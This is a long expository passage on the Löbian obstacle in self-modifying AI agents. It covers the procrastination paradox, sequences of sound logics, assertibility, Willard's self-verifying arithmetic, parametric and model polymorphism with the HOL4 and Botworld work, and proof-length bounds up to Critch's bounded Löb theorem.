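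Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a button, and it doesn't matter when. At each time step, an agent either presses the button or leaves it to the next agent, which has the same design. Fallenstein and Soares describe how the agent might reason. If it does not press now, the next agent will either press or have found an argument that somebody will press later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so there is no harm in waiting. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

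In the formal version, pressing is worth 1 and is also the agent's fallback action. Waiting is worth whatever the next agent's choice is worth. The next agent either takes the fallback, which is worth 1, or acts on a proof that its choice is worth at least as much. With the soundness schema for its own logic, the present agent can prove that waiting is as good as pressing. But that schema makes its logic inconsistent, so the agent can prove anything, and one would expect it to make bad decisions.

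Herreshoff's logics are consistent, but agents that use them can still wait forever. Suppose agent n looks for a reasonably short proof in T–n that a later agent will press the button. It waits if it finds one and presses if it doesn't. Agent 0 can prove that agent 1 will either press or find a proof in T–1 that a later agent will. Because agent 0 has the soundness schema for T–1, it concludes that some later agent will press, and it waits. Agent 1 waits for the same reason, using the schema for T–2, as does every later agent with the next schema. Agent 0 expects the waiting to end at generation N, where an agent with only PA would lack this argument and press the button, but there is no generation N.

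This delay is possible because each agent in an endless line accepts the soundness schema for statements of the form "at some time, this will happen". A consistent logic can still allow the delay, because no finite record of events contradicts such a statement. For each step, the logic can prove that nobody presses the button at that step, and it can also prove that somebody presses it at some step, without proving a contradiction. Logicians call such a logic ω-inconsistent. To protect the goal, the logic has to be 1-consistent, so that it never proves that a search will succeed when it won't. T–0 fails this test because it proves that a search for a contradiction in ZF will succeed.

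An agent that uses ZFC will press the button if it cannot prove that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. Removing the obstacle carelessly brings the paradox back.

Not everyone finds the paradox troubling. One comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post that reproduces the delay for agents that reason with probabilities, compares the argument to an induction with no base case. Each agent's conclusion depends on the next agent, and there is no last agent. In a finite universe, or with a deadline set by the first agent, the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button. Other comments question whether a reasoner should have to give correct answers about infinite situations that no real machine will meet. The reply is that a person sees immediately that waiting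 will not work, even in the infinite case, so a logic that recommends waiting fails to capture something about how people reason.

Discounting the future would also remove the paradox. If the reward for pressing shrinks at each step, waiting is worth less than pressing. But this changes the goal, perhaps in an unwelcome way. One of the replies raises the question of whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts for a limited time could ever be almost as good as one that goes on indefinitely.

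The paradox is a weak forecast of how machines will fail, because designers can set deadlines. It is more useful as a test of a proposed logic, because it exposes false theorems that a search for contradictions would never find.

### Goals that fail at a definite moment

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a version of Herreshoff's sequence in which every logic is sound. They replaced the soundness schema for the next logic with the weaker claim that the next logic is consistent. The new T–n is PA plus "if n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then T–(n+1) is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, then so is T–(n+1), which means the added axiom is true and T–n proves nothing false.

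Consistency is enough to justify trusting a logic that contains PA about Π1 statements, which have the form "for every y, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. If a Π1 statement is false, it has a counterexample, and PA can verify the counterexample by calculation. A logic that contains PA and proves the false statement is therefore inconsistent. So if T–n proves that T–(n+1) is consistent, it also proves that every Π1 statement provable in T–(n+1) is true.

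Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". If a computer could simulate the world, this goal would mean that, for every time t, a finite calculation shows the world still intact at t. Any failure would happen at a definite moment. "Somebody presses the button at some time" is not suitable, because it can't fail at any definite moment. "Somebody presses the button within a thousand steps" is suitable, because a finite calculation settles it. Agents with that goal can pass the task along only until the deadline.

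The undiscounted button goal is therefore not among the statements for which each agent can trust the next. Endless delay does not recur, because a sound logic proves only true statements. If an agent with such a logic waits because it has proved that a later agent will press the button, a later agent will press it.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Such an agent needs to prove that an action is worth at least as much as the fallback, which means comparing two infinite sums. Fallenstein and Soares restate this comparison as the claim that, for every pair of finite horizons, the action's reward up to the first horizon, plus the most that could still follow, is at least the fallback's reward up to the second. If the rewards and discounts are computable rational numbers, a finite calculation can check each pair, so the comparison becomes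 a Π1 statement.

These logics become weaker along the line, because each proves everything its successor proves and also proves that its successor is consistent, which the successor cannot prove about itself. But mathematicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease for ever, so from some point on all the logics have equal strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the same strength as PA from the start.

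### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver leaves PA's rules in place and changes what an agent may act on. The idea is to add a predicate for statements that are "assertible", meaning that they have a perfect rational justification. Such a justification need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Write WA for "A is assertible". Among the axioms are:

- A → WA.
- W(A → B) → (WA → WB).
- If WA(n) holds for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

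The last of these has no counterpart for provability in PA, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. In exchange, Weaver gives up the step from WA to A. That step might be circular, since the principle WA → A implies that every justification is sound, including any that used the principle itself. Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle, the rule that either A or not-A holds, for statements that contain W.

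A version of the liar paradox shows why both must be dropped. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible by the first axiom, but also not assertible by its definition. So L is false, and by the first axiom "L is false" is assertible. No contradiction follows so far. But if WL implied L, the falsity of L would show that L is not assertible, which is L itself, and the system would contradict itself.

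Excluded middle also causes a problem, because it would force the system to accept that a contradiction is assertible. If L is assertible, then L and its negation are both assertible, and so is a contradiction. If L is not assertible, then L is true, which we have already refuted.

One further axiom states that all the basic axioms are assertible. The system can then show that each line of any of its own proofs is assertible, so it proves that all its theorems are assertible. For every n, the system proves that "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this system" is provable, and therefore assertible. By the third axiom, its consistency is assertible. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because the system does not prove its consistency outright.

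The agent may now take an action if it proves either A or WA, where A is whatever statement permits the action. MIRI's 2014 interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* illustrates the gain with a spaceship. The builder has proved that the ship is safe if an unsettled conjecture is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the conjecture is false. An ordinary proof-based agent cannot build the ship, because it knows only that the ship is either safe or provably safe. An agent with the new rule can, because "the ship is safe" is assertible in both cases. The rule handles all four kinds of trust on Weaver's list.

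Assertibility would be useless if it applied to false sentences. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves WA for a false arithmetical sentence A, nor WWA, nor any longer finite string of Ws followed by A. Consistency is not enough here either, because a system built on the consistent but unsound theory "PA plus PA is inconsistent" proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

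Each time an agent delegates the power to act, it uses up a W. Let W⁹G stand for the goal G with nine Ws in front. An agent that only has to prove W⁹G can build a child that has to prove W⁸G. If the child acts, then W⁸G is provable given its action, so W⁸G is assertible, which gives the parent W⁹G. The grandchild has to prove W⁷G, and so on. The chain stops at an agent that must prove G with no W in front. If the goal is for the button to be pressed, that agent has to press it, so delegation can delay the press only a limited number of times.

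Weaver makes the chain endless by replacing the 9 with κ, an "infinite" whole number that has no definite value, so the agents can count down from it for ever. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism uses a similar device. All the agents use the same logic, and because κ has no definite value, the requirements on parent and child are effectively equivalent.

Endless delay returns with κ. Suppose each agent activates the next one if it can prove that it may, and otherwise presses the button. Each agent can then prove that the next will act, and that it will act only on a proof meeting its own standard. That is enough for Weaver's argument for delegation, so every agent may activate the next and none presses the button. The theorem about false sentences does not prevent this, because it covers only definite finite numbers of Ws.

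In the interview, Weaver says this danger is one reason it is unclear whether a machine should be allowed to build a duplicate of itself and delegate its goals to the copy. Weaver also cites a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that formalizes the idea that only nonstandard solutions are possible. Weaver suspects that the usual description of the problem leaves out something essential.

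### Knowledge without introspection

Philosophers and game theorists often describe agents with epistemic logic, in which Kφ means that the agent knows φ and Bφ means that it believes φ. Ahrenbach (2024) argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the usual versions fail once the agent can think about self-referential sentences. Most of them contain two plausible principles, that whatever the agent knows is true (Kφ → φ) and that when it knows something, it knows that it knows it (Kφ → KKφ, called positive introspection).

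Positive introspection corresponds to the provability condition P3, and these logics also have counterparts of P1 and P2, so Löb's theorem applies to K. Since Kφ → φ is an axiom for every φ, it follows that the agent knows every sentence, including the false ones. The standard logic of belief has a similar defect. It assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, which by Löb's theorem implies that the agent believes one.

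Ahrenbach's remedy is to give up positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. This also means giving up negative introspection, the principle that an agent that does not know something knows that it doesn't, because that principle implies positive introspection if whatever is known is true. The two proposed logics keep a weaker link between belief and knowledge. In one, an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it fails to know φ, and in the other, it does not know that it fails to know φ.

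Without positive introspection, the proof of Löb's theorem fails at its sixth line. But both logics still assume that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem, and these two assumptions lead to a contradiction. Let D be the sentence "the agent knows that D is false". If D is true, the agent knows that D is false, so D is false. This proves that D is false. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows that D is false, which makes D true.

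This is the paradox of the knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Ahrenbach counts a logic as safe if it lacks one of the conditions for Löb's theorem, but lacking a condition does not rule out other contradictions. Ahrenbach also insists that any advanced agent will be able to reason about self-referential sentences, so the two logics do not solve the problem by the paper's own standard.

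A proof-based agent could not use this remedy. If "knows" means "has a proof in PA", positive introspection is P3, which is a theorem, so the designer cannot drop it.

Ahrenbach does not consider lines of successors, but applying these logics to the button brings back the delay. Suppose each agent waits if it knows that a later agent will press. The next agent will either press or know that a later one will, and what it knows is true, so the present agent knows that somebody will press later. It waits, and so does every agent after it. This reasoning does not use positive introspection.

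### Arithmetic that declares its own consistency

A more radical option is to weaken arithmetic until Gödel's second theorem no longer applies. *Self-verifying axiom systems, the incompleteness theorem and related reflection principles* (2001), by the computer scientist Dan Willard, describes systems based on subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication. They can express "x times y is z" and check that 3 times 4 is 12, but they do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Such systems can prove their own consistency for certain methods of proof.

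Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow so fast. Starting from 1 and doubling a hundred times, which takes only addition, gives a number with 31 digits, while starting from 2 and squaring a hundred times gives one with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. To formalise Gödel's argument, a system has to prove that the codes of certain long proofs exist, and these codes can be vastly larger than those of the proofs it starts from. A system that does not guarantee that products exist cannot always prove this.

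The system can then include its own consistency as an axiom. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) shows that such systems prove all of PA's Π1 theorems, so they keep PA's results of the form "this program never halts". They lose guarantees that something always exists, such as the product of two large numbers.

Their rules of deduction are also more restricted. They can use the semantic tableau, for example, which proves a sentence by assuming its negation and breaking this down until every possibility contains a contradiction. A tableau proof does not use modus ponens to combine earlier results, so the system cannot simply join two proofs as P2 requires. Willard's *An exploration of the partial respects ...* shows that such systems can still allow modus ponens for roughly the Π1 statements and their negations.

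Little more can be restored. Willard (2020) finds in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* that the exception disappears if a tableau may use "A or not A" as an axiom for any A. The exception survives if the system has to derive the law as a theorem each time. As an axiom, the law lets a proof split into a case where A holds and a case where it doesn't, which has much the same effect as modus ponens.

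Without needing a descending sequence or a false axiom, an agent that used one of these systems could prove that a copy with exactly the same logic is consistent. For any particular false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 8, it could conclude that the copy will never prove it. But it still could not have the full soundness schema. The argument with the sentence D also works with "the system proves" in place of "the agent knows", because it needs neither P2 nor P3.

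Consistency gives such an agent no reason to believe a copy's proof that somebody will press the button later, so it does not justify the endless delay. As long as the system's axioms are true, any proof the agent finds that somebody will press is correct. But the agent has to give up part of ordinary mathematics for this. It can multiply particular numbers, but it cannot prove that multiplication always gives an answer.

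## Trust for an unspecified number of steps: parametric and model polymorphism

An infinite sequence of agents can also share one logic and keep all of PA if each agent proves only that its successor is safe for κ steps, rather than forever. Here κ is an unspecified whole number. Fallenstein proposed this method, called parametric polymorphism, in the 2012 post *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included it in their 2013 report.

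### A game of trusting programs

The post introduces the problem through a game. You start with a score of 1. An opponent shows you a program's source code, and you can take your winnings, double your score, or self-destruct and lose everything. If you double, that program makes the next choice after the opponent shows it another program, and so on. The opponent wants you to self-destruct. You should therefore double only if the program will never self-destruct and will double only on programs that are safe in the same way.

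Doubling in this game corresponds to approving a successor. As in the descending chain of logics, a player that doubles only when PA+7 proves a program safe can approve a player that uses PA+6, but not a copy of itself.

A programmer could instead write a player that contains its own source code and doubles whenever it sees an exact copy. This player would reject a copy with a trivial change, such as a longer time limit. Wei Dai found more interesting uses for the trick, and asked Fallenstein for a problem that parametric polymorphism could solve but self-recognition could not. Fallenstein had no example at the time.

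A program is safe for n steps if neither it nor any chain of approvals starting with it can end in self-destruction within n rounds. Every program is safe for 0 steps. Fallenstein's player doubles when it finds a proof that the program is safe for κ steps.

### The axioms for κ

The player looks for its proofs in PAκ. This is PA with an extra symbol κ, which stands for a whole number, and an axiom of the following form for every formula φ(x):

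> If κ > 0, then, for every x, if PAκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ – 1 in place of κ.

Suppose PAκ proves that a program is safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, the axiom implies that the program is safe for κ – 1 steps. An early version of the axiom had no variable x and covered only single sentences. A reader's comments helped Fallenstein find a gap in the proof. The player has to reason about every program the opponent might show, so it needs an axiom that covers all of them at once.

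These axioms concern proofs in PAκ itself, and a logic that vouches for its own proofs is usually inconsistent. Fallenstein shows by induction that PAκ is not only consistent but sound, whatever number κ stands for:

- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms assert nothing. Only PA's axioms remain, so everything PAκ proves is true.
- Suppose everything PAκ proves is true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. If PAκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true when κ is n. The axiom asserts φ(x) with κ – 1 in place of κ, and κ – 1 is n. The axiom is therefore true, and so is everything that follows from it.

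The induction relies on a proof being just a list of symbols. Whether a proof exists in PAκ does not depend on which number κ stands for, although the truth of its conclusion may.

Gödel's second theorem still applies. If φ is 0 = 1, the axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then PAκ is consistent". PAκ would prove its own consistency if it also proved κ > 0, but it can't, because everything it proves is true when κ is 0.

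The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works on values of many types. An example is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. In a simple system of types, no function can take itself as input, because a function's type is always more complex than its input's, but a polymorphic identity function can take itself as input because its two occurrences can have different types. Similarly, a proof in PAκ holds for every value of κ, and the axiom for one value relies on the same proof at the value below. Critch's theorem about proofs of limited length shares only the word "parametric" with this idea.

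### A chain with κ equal to 3

Fallenstein's player can now approve a program of its own design. To do so, it has to prove in PAκ that the program is safe for κ steps:

1. The program does not self-destruct when it makes its own choice.
2. If it doubles on another program p, then PAκ proves that p is safe for κ steps.
3. So if κ > 0, then p is safe for κ – 1 steps.
4. So the program is safe for κ steps.

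The player can prove lines 1 and 2 by reading the code. Line 3 uses the new axiom. In line 4, the program's own choice accounts for one step and p accounts for the other κ – 1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The argument doesn't depend on how long the program searches for proofs, so it also works for a version with a different time limit.

Suppose κ is 3 and the parent chooses in round 1. It has to show that the child is safe for three steps, which are rounds 2, 3 and 4. The child chooses in round 2, and approves a grandchild only after proving that the grandchild is safe for κ steps, which would be rounds 3, 4 and 5. The axiom lets the parent count on only rounds 3 and 4, but the parent needs nothing beyond round 4. The guarantee it has for the grandchild is one step shorter than the one it needs for the child and starts one step later, so both end in the same round.

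The table follows the parent's argument down the line.

| Agent | Round in which it chooses | Steps guaranteed | Rounds covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 2 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Grandchild | 3 | 2 | 3, 4 |
| Great-grandchild | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Next agent | 5 | 0 | none |

In the descending chain of logics, the numbers fell because each agent used a weaker logic than its parent. Here they fall only within the parent's reasoning. When the child makes its own choice, it uses the same logic and test as its parent, so it can approve a grandchild for a full κ steps.

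### What the agent cannot conclude about κ

We know that everything PAκ proves is true for every value of κ. So if PAκ proves that a program is safe for κ steps, the program is safe for any number of steps. It therefore never self-destructs, since it would have to do so in some particular round.

The agent can't reason this way. Suppose PAκ had a rule for replacing κ with any number in a theorem, and its axioms covered proofs that use the rule. From "if κ > 0, then this system is consistent", the system could infer "if 1 > 0, then this system is consistent". It would then prove its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent.

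The agent therefore has to allow that κ may be 0 and that its successors may use an inconsistent logic. It can still approve them, because its test disregards everything after κ steps. The designers get an agent whose successors are safe for ever, but only because the designers know something about κ that the agent cannot use. Fallenstein's post leaves open whether the method is "just a hack" or a step towards a real solution.

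PAκ also proves no new theorems of ordinary arithmetic. If a PAκ proof ends in a sentence that does not mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout makes the new axioms trivial and turns the proof into one in PA. An agent that needs Goodstein's theorem must therefore start from a stronger base, such as ZFC, to which the designers can add κ in the same way. Its successors can then all keep that strength, unlike those in the descending chain.

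Like Fallenstein and Christiano's sequence of sound logics, the method works best for goals that can fail only at a definite moment. Suppose an agent must prove that somebody will press the button no more than κ steps from now. Everything PAκ proves is true when κ is 0, so the agent can prove this only for an action that presses the button immediately. This rules out endless delay, but it also prevents the agent from waiting when it has a good reason to. An agent with a fixed deadline can still wait, because it only has to show that nobody misses the deadline within κ steps.

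### Successors that improve on a fallback plan

The agents that Fallenstein and Soares describe, which depart from their fallback only for an action they have proved at least as good, must prove three things before they install a successor:

1. The value of installing the child is the average value of the child's responses to what it might observe, weighted by probability. This average includes the possibility that the child never gets to respond, for example because something interferes with its hardware.
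2. If the child always used its own fallback, this value would be at least that of the parent's fallback.
3. Whatever the child observes, its actual response is at least as good as its fallback.

The parent can then conclude that installing the child is at least as good as its own fallback. Lines 1 and 2 are facts about the environment, while line 3 again requires the soundness schema for the child's logic.

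*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) gives the same proof for environments that a causal graph can describe. Each node in such a graph is a variable, and arrows lead from causes to effects. An agent is a node that computes its outputs from its inputs, and it builds a successor by setting another node to run a particular program. The parent must be able to prove that its action will make that node run the child's program. The child can have a different internal design from its parent, as long as it departs from its fallback only when it has a proof.

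Soares also relaxes the requirement that installation always works, since a cosmic ray or a rival agent might prevent it. Suppose the parent's fallback is worth 10, and an attempted installation has a 1 per cent chance of failing and leaving the parent with 0. If the child's fallback is worth 10.2, attempting the installation is worth at least 0.99 × 10.2, or about 10.1, so the parent can approve it. If the child's fallback is worth only 10, that lower bound falls to 9.9, and the parent cannot approve the child by this argument, even if the child would probably find something much better than its fallback.

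Parametric polymorphism provides a weaker version of the soundness schema that these proofs need, but it does not combine easily with utilities. Suppose an agent compares actions by their total reward over the next κ steps. An action that loses 1 unit of reward now and gains 5 at the next step is worse than doing nothing if κ is 1. PAκ's theorems must hold for that value of κ too, so PAκ cannot prove that the action is better, and the agent never takes it. One remedy would be to include the most reward that could still arrive after κ steps, as Fallenstein and Soares do when they compare infinite sums of discounted rewards.

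A later proposal removed the limit of κ steps from the goal. The agent can ask an oracle whether κ is greater than a given number n, and the oracle always answers yes. The agent may then act on a proof that its action achieves the goal if κ > n. However, it still expects the line of trustworthy successors to end after a finite number of generations.

To correct this expectation, the proposer let κ stand for an ordinal, which could be infinite. A critic replied that any chain of agents that counts down through the ordinals must end, and that even the finite version reduced to Fallenstein's original method. The proposer disagreed, because the original agent's goal covers only κ steps, while the new agent's goal has no such limit. The critic then suspected that the new agents could put off pressing a button forever, and the proposer agreed. The version with ordinals also had a more basic fault.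 Its proof had to subtract 1 from κ, but an ordinal such as ω has no ordinal immediately before it, so the proposer withdrew it.

### A model of the logic inside the logic

Model polymorphism also matches a falling number of steps to a rising level of trust. It derives the trust from an assumption that very large sets exist, whereas parametric polymorphism adds an axiom about the logic's own proofs. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implemented the method in HOL4, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. HOL4's logic is higher-order logic (HOL), which can make general statements about functions and sets, not just individual objects.

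Fallenstein and Kumar use HOL both as the logic under study, which they call inner HOL, and as the logic in which they reason about it, which they call outer HOL. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar and other collaborators had already defined within HOL what it means for HOL to prove something and what a model of HOL is. A model is a structure that gives a meaning to every expression in the logic and makes all the axioms true.

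This earlier work included a soundness theorem, which states that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Getting from "inner HOL proves φ" to φ also requires a model of inner HOL in which the inner version of φ means the same as φ does outside.

HOL cannot prove that a model of itself exists, since it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that one of outer HOL's types, μ, has as many members as a strongly inaccessible cardinal. An uncountable cardinal is strongly inaccessible if every smaller set has fewer than that many subsets, and combining fewer than that many smaller sets never produces a set that large. The members of μ can then serve as the sets of an entire set theory, in which inner HOL has a model. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, but set theorists often study what follows if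 one does.

Most of the work went into matching the meanings of expressions in inner and outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar define a function that sends each object of outer HOL to a copy of it among the members of μ. Their software takes an expression such as "the successor of x" and proves that the inner version denotes the copy of the successor of x. It builds this proof from the smallest parts of the expression upwards, and repeats outer HOL's definitions inside inner HOL one by one. The software can't copy μ itself, because μ does not fit inside one of its own members.

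The code for this automation is about 1,800 lines long, with another 1,000 lines or so of supporting proofs. For any proposition φ that does not involve μ, it can produce a theorem of this form:

> If a large enough inaccessible cardinal exists and inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

It can even do this for a false proposition, and the theorem then shows that inner HOL does not prove the proposition if the cardinal exists. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because outer HOL assumes that the cardinal exists, while proofs in inner HOL are not allowed to assume this.

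### An operating system that replaces itself

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the use of these theorems with an operating system that can replace itself with an updated version but must never overwrite a certain file. The simplest safe design accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version will protect the file until the next replacement, and only if the code for accepting updates is unchanged. To verify this system, the programmers need to show only once that its proof checker works and that the statements it accepts as proven are true.

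A more flexible system would let an update change the replacement code too, but would require a proof that the new version is safe, including any later versions that its replacement code might accept. The new version may then have to trust proofs about its own successor in the same way. The basic theorem does not allow this because it relies on an inaccessible cardinal that the inner proof cannot assume. If the inner proof also assumes one, the outer argument needs a second, larger one.

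The solution is to index a tower of such cardinals by a number t. LCA(0) states only that μ is at least as large as HOL's basic infinite type. LCA(t + 1) states that μ is inaccessible and contains a strictly smaller collection that satisfies LCA(t). In effect, LCA(3) describes a tower of three inaccessible cardinals. For any suitable statement Safe(t, v) about a number t and a version v, Fallenstein and Kumar prove:

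> If inner HOL proves that LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v) for every t, then LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t.

The outer argument needs one more cardinal than the inner proof. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, protects the file for t updates. The system accepts version v only if given a proof that, for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v).

Suppose the programmers want to show that the original version is safe for three updates, and they have already checked everything except its replacement code. After the first update, some version v takes over and must be safe for the remaining two. Its proof shows this assuming a tower of two cardinals. By the theorem, a tower of three lets the programmers conclude that v really is safe for two updates. So LCA(3) implies that the original version is safe for three.

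By the same argument, LCA(t) implies that the original version is safe for t updates, for every t. This has the form that the system requires of a new version. Moving outwards adds one cardinal to the tower, while moving to the next version leaves one fewer update, so the requirement stays the same. A new version can therefore reason the same way about its own successors. The method is called model polymorphism because the proof may build a different model of inner HOL for each t.

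Someone still has to assume, from outside the system, that LCA(t) holds for every t, much as we know from outside PAκ that κ can be any number. Assuming that a Mahlo cardinal exists would be enough, but that is much stronger than assuming a single inaccessible cardinal. It is odd for the safety of a computer file to depend on a Mahlo cardinal, although set theorists do work with them.

Other proof assistants have handled self-replacement without such assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar discuss Milawa, which can replace its entire proof checker given a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could also prove. The new checker may shorten proofs, but it never lets the system prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would instead require a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true.

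The 2015 paper automated the proofs of these reflection principles and left building a self-modifying system for later work. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, did not count model polymorphism itself as a contribution of the paper, because Fallenstein had proposed it earlier.

### The attempt to build an agent

Ramana Kumar next tried to build a small agent that could use model polymorphism. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended $36,750 for the project, according to *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016). The project aimed to find out what goes wrong when a pen-and-paper method is turned into working software, and to encourage the developers of proof assistants to support this kind of reasoning. The repository for the 2015 code, *hol-reflection*, also credits a grant from the institute.

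The setting was Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. Soares had already shown how to represent Botworld as a causal graph, in which an agent that knows the rules can prove that a program it installs in a nearby robot will run. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes the task as building a robot that can rewrite itself into a provably safe robot with the same overall design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that no other robot ever destroys a particular robot.

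By January 2017 they had formally described Botworld and designed an agent with an untrusted proposer and a trusted checker. They had only partly proved that the design works correctly, and their library for model polymorphism was unfinished. Some of the tools they relied on were also still in development, including Candle, a theorem prover intended to verify itself.

Running the proposer was difficult in practice because the checker has to run a program that it receives as data and then examine the result. Researchers were still working out how to verify a programming language that can do this safely. Kumar and Fallenstein therefore pasted the proposer's code directly into the surrounding program.

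The size of the proofs was another difficulty. To justify even one action, the proposer's proof has to include a copy of Botworld's rules, the agent's utility function and all the machinery of model polymorphism. The running time of the 2015 library grew faster than linearly with the number of definitions. A second library avoided some of this work by introducing definitions as axioms wherever possible.

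Kumar and Fallenstein still thought it possible to build a self-improving Botworld agent, but with more effort than they had expected. In their slides, they estimated that it would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into the tools the project needed. Even then, the agent would exist in a small simulated world whose rules it knows completely.

The agent was still unfinished two years later, when Creighton interviewed Kumar for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019). Kumar described proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in HOL as a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype would require. Kumar also suggested a different solution, MIRI's logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring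 proofs.

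## What changes when proofs have limited length

The Löbian obstacle concerns proofs of any length, but a real machine can search only finitely many. Suppose the child stops searching once it has checked every string of at most k characters. Its parent then needs only □_k φ → φ ("if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ") for the sentences φ on which the child might act, rather than the full soundness schema.

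PA proves □_k φ → φ for any particular φ and k, even when φ is false. If φ has a proof of at most k characters, then PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If φ has no such proof, PA can prove this by a finite check of every string of at most k characters. The conditional then follows because its premise is false. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, because the theorem's hypothesis covers proofs of every length.

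Limiting the length of proofs makes the previously impossible proof possible in principle, but it can be too long to write out. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of at most 1,000 characters, so nobody could write out a proof that checks them one at a time.

Shorter proofs sometimes exist, but they can still exceed the length limit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show this with a small program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will choose D. It chooses C if it finds one and D otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and choose C, making the proof's conclusion false, so a sound system has no such proof. The search therefore fails and the program chooses D, but every proof that it does so has more than k characters. A proof that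 the search fails must be about as long, because a few more lines would turn it into a proof that the program chooses D.

### What it costs to rule out a contradiction

At the simplest, a parent might want to know that its child will not find a proof of a contradiction within n characters. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what logicians know about the length of proofs of this statement. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a system's own proof of it has at least n^ε characters, for some positive ε, and asked whether the length could be kept to a polynomial in n. Pudlák proved that it can for theories including PA and ZF.

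The short proofs use a partial definition of truth. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but PA can define it for sentences of limited complexity, and a proof of at most n characters contains only such sentences. PA can therefore show that the axioms in the proof are true and that each step preserves truth, so the last line is true and cannot be 0 = 1.

Friedman's lower bound adapts Gödel's argument, using a sentence that means "I have no proof of at most n characters". This sentence is true, so any proof of it must be longer than n characters. It also follows by a short argument from the statement that no contradiction has a proof of about n characters. A very short proof of that statement would therefore give the sentence a proof of at most n characters, which is impossible.

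The statement itself takes only about log n characters to write, since only n grows. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that Gödel's second theorem follows. If a system proved its own consistency outright, it could substitute any number n into the result and obtain a proof of about log n characters, which is less than n^ε for large n.

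For proof systems with a rule for naming an object once its existence has been proved, Pudlák reports a lower bound on proof length of about n/(log n)², and certain theories with finitely many axioms have proofs whose length is at most a fixed multiple of n. The parent's proof is then nearly as long as the longest proof the child can find, or longer.

Suppose that ruling out a contradiction of n characters takes 10n characters. A parent that can search up to 10¹² characters could vouch for a child that searches up to 10¹¹, which could vouch for one that searches up to 10¹⁰, and the line would end after about twelve generations. This would be the descending chain again, with search limits in place of logics. It would not arise if a proof of about n characters were enough, but Duclaux and colleagues describe that as an open question. (Logical inductors avoid the expense by coming to believe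 such statements without proving them.)

The proofs a parent needs probably become much longer when the child's logic is stronger than its own. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) records Pudlák's conjecture that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs that "T plus T is consistent" yields no contradiction within n characters. Proving this will be hard, because P ≠ NP follows even from the weaker claim that for every theory there is some stronger theory for which it has no such polynomial-length proofs. The conjecture also has to be about substantially stronger theories, because Pavel Hrubeš found true sentences that a theory cannot prove but can add to its axioms while the original theory still has polynomial-length proofs ruling out short contradictions.

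*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who considers only proofs of feasible length meaningful. If the conjectured lower bounds hold, any proof she accepts in a weak system would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so it might not convince her that looking for a contradiction is pointless. A parent with limited time would be in the same position with a child whose logic is much stronger.

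### Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem

A parent could avoid paying separately for each k if a single proof covered every search limit at once. Critch showed in 2016 that this brings back Löb's conclusion. The theorem, which appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, concerns a formula p(k) that may depend on k, and a function f that sets the permitted length of proof:

> Suppose the system proves that, for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k). Then there is a number k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k > k̂.

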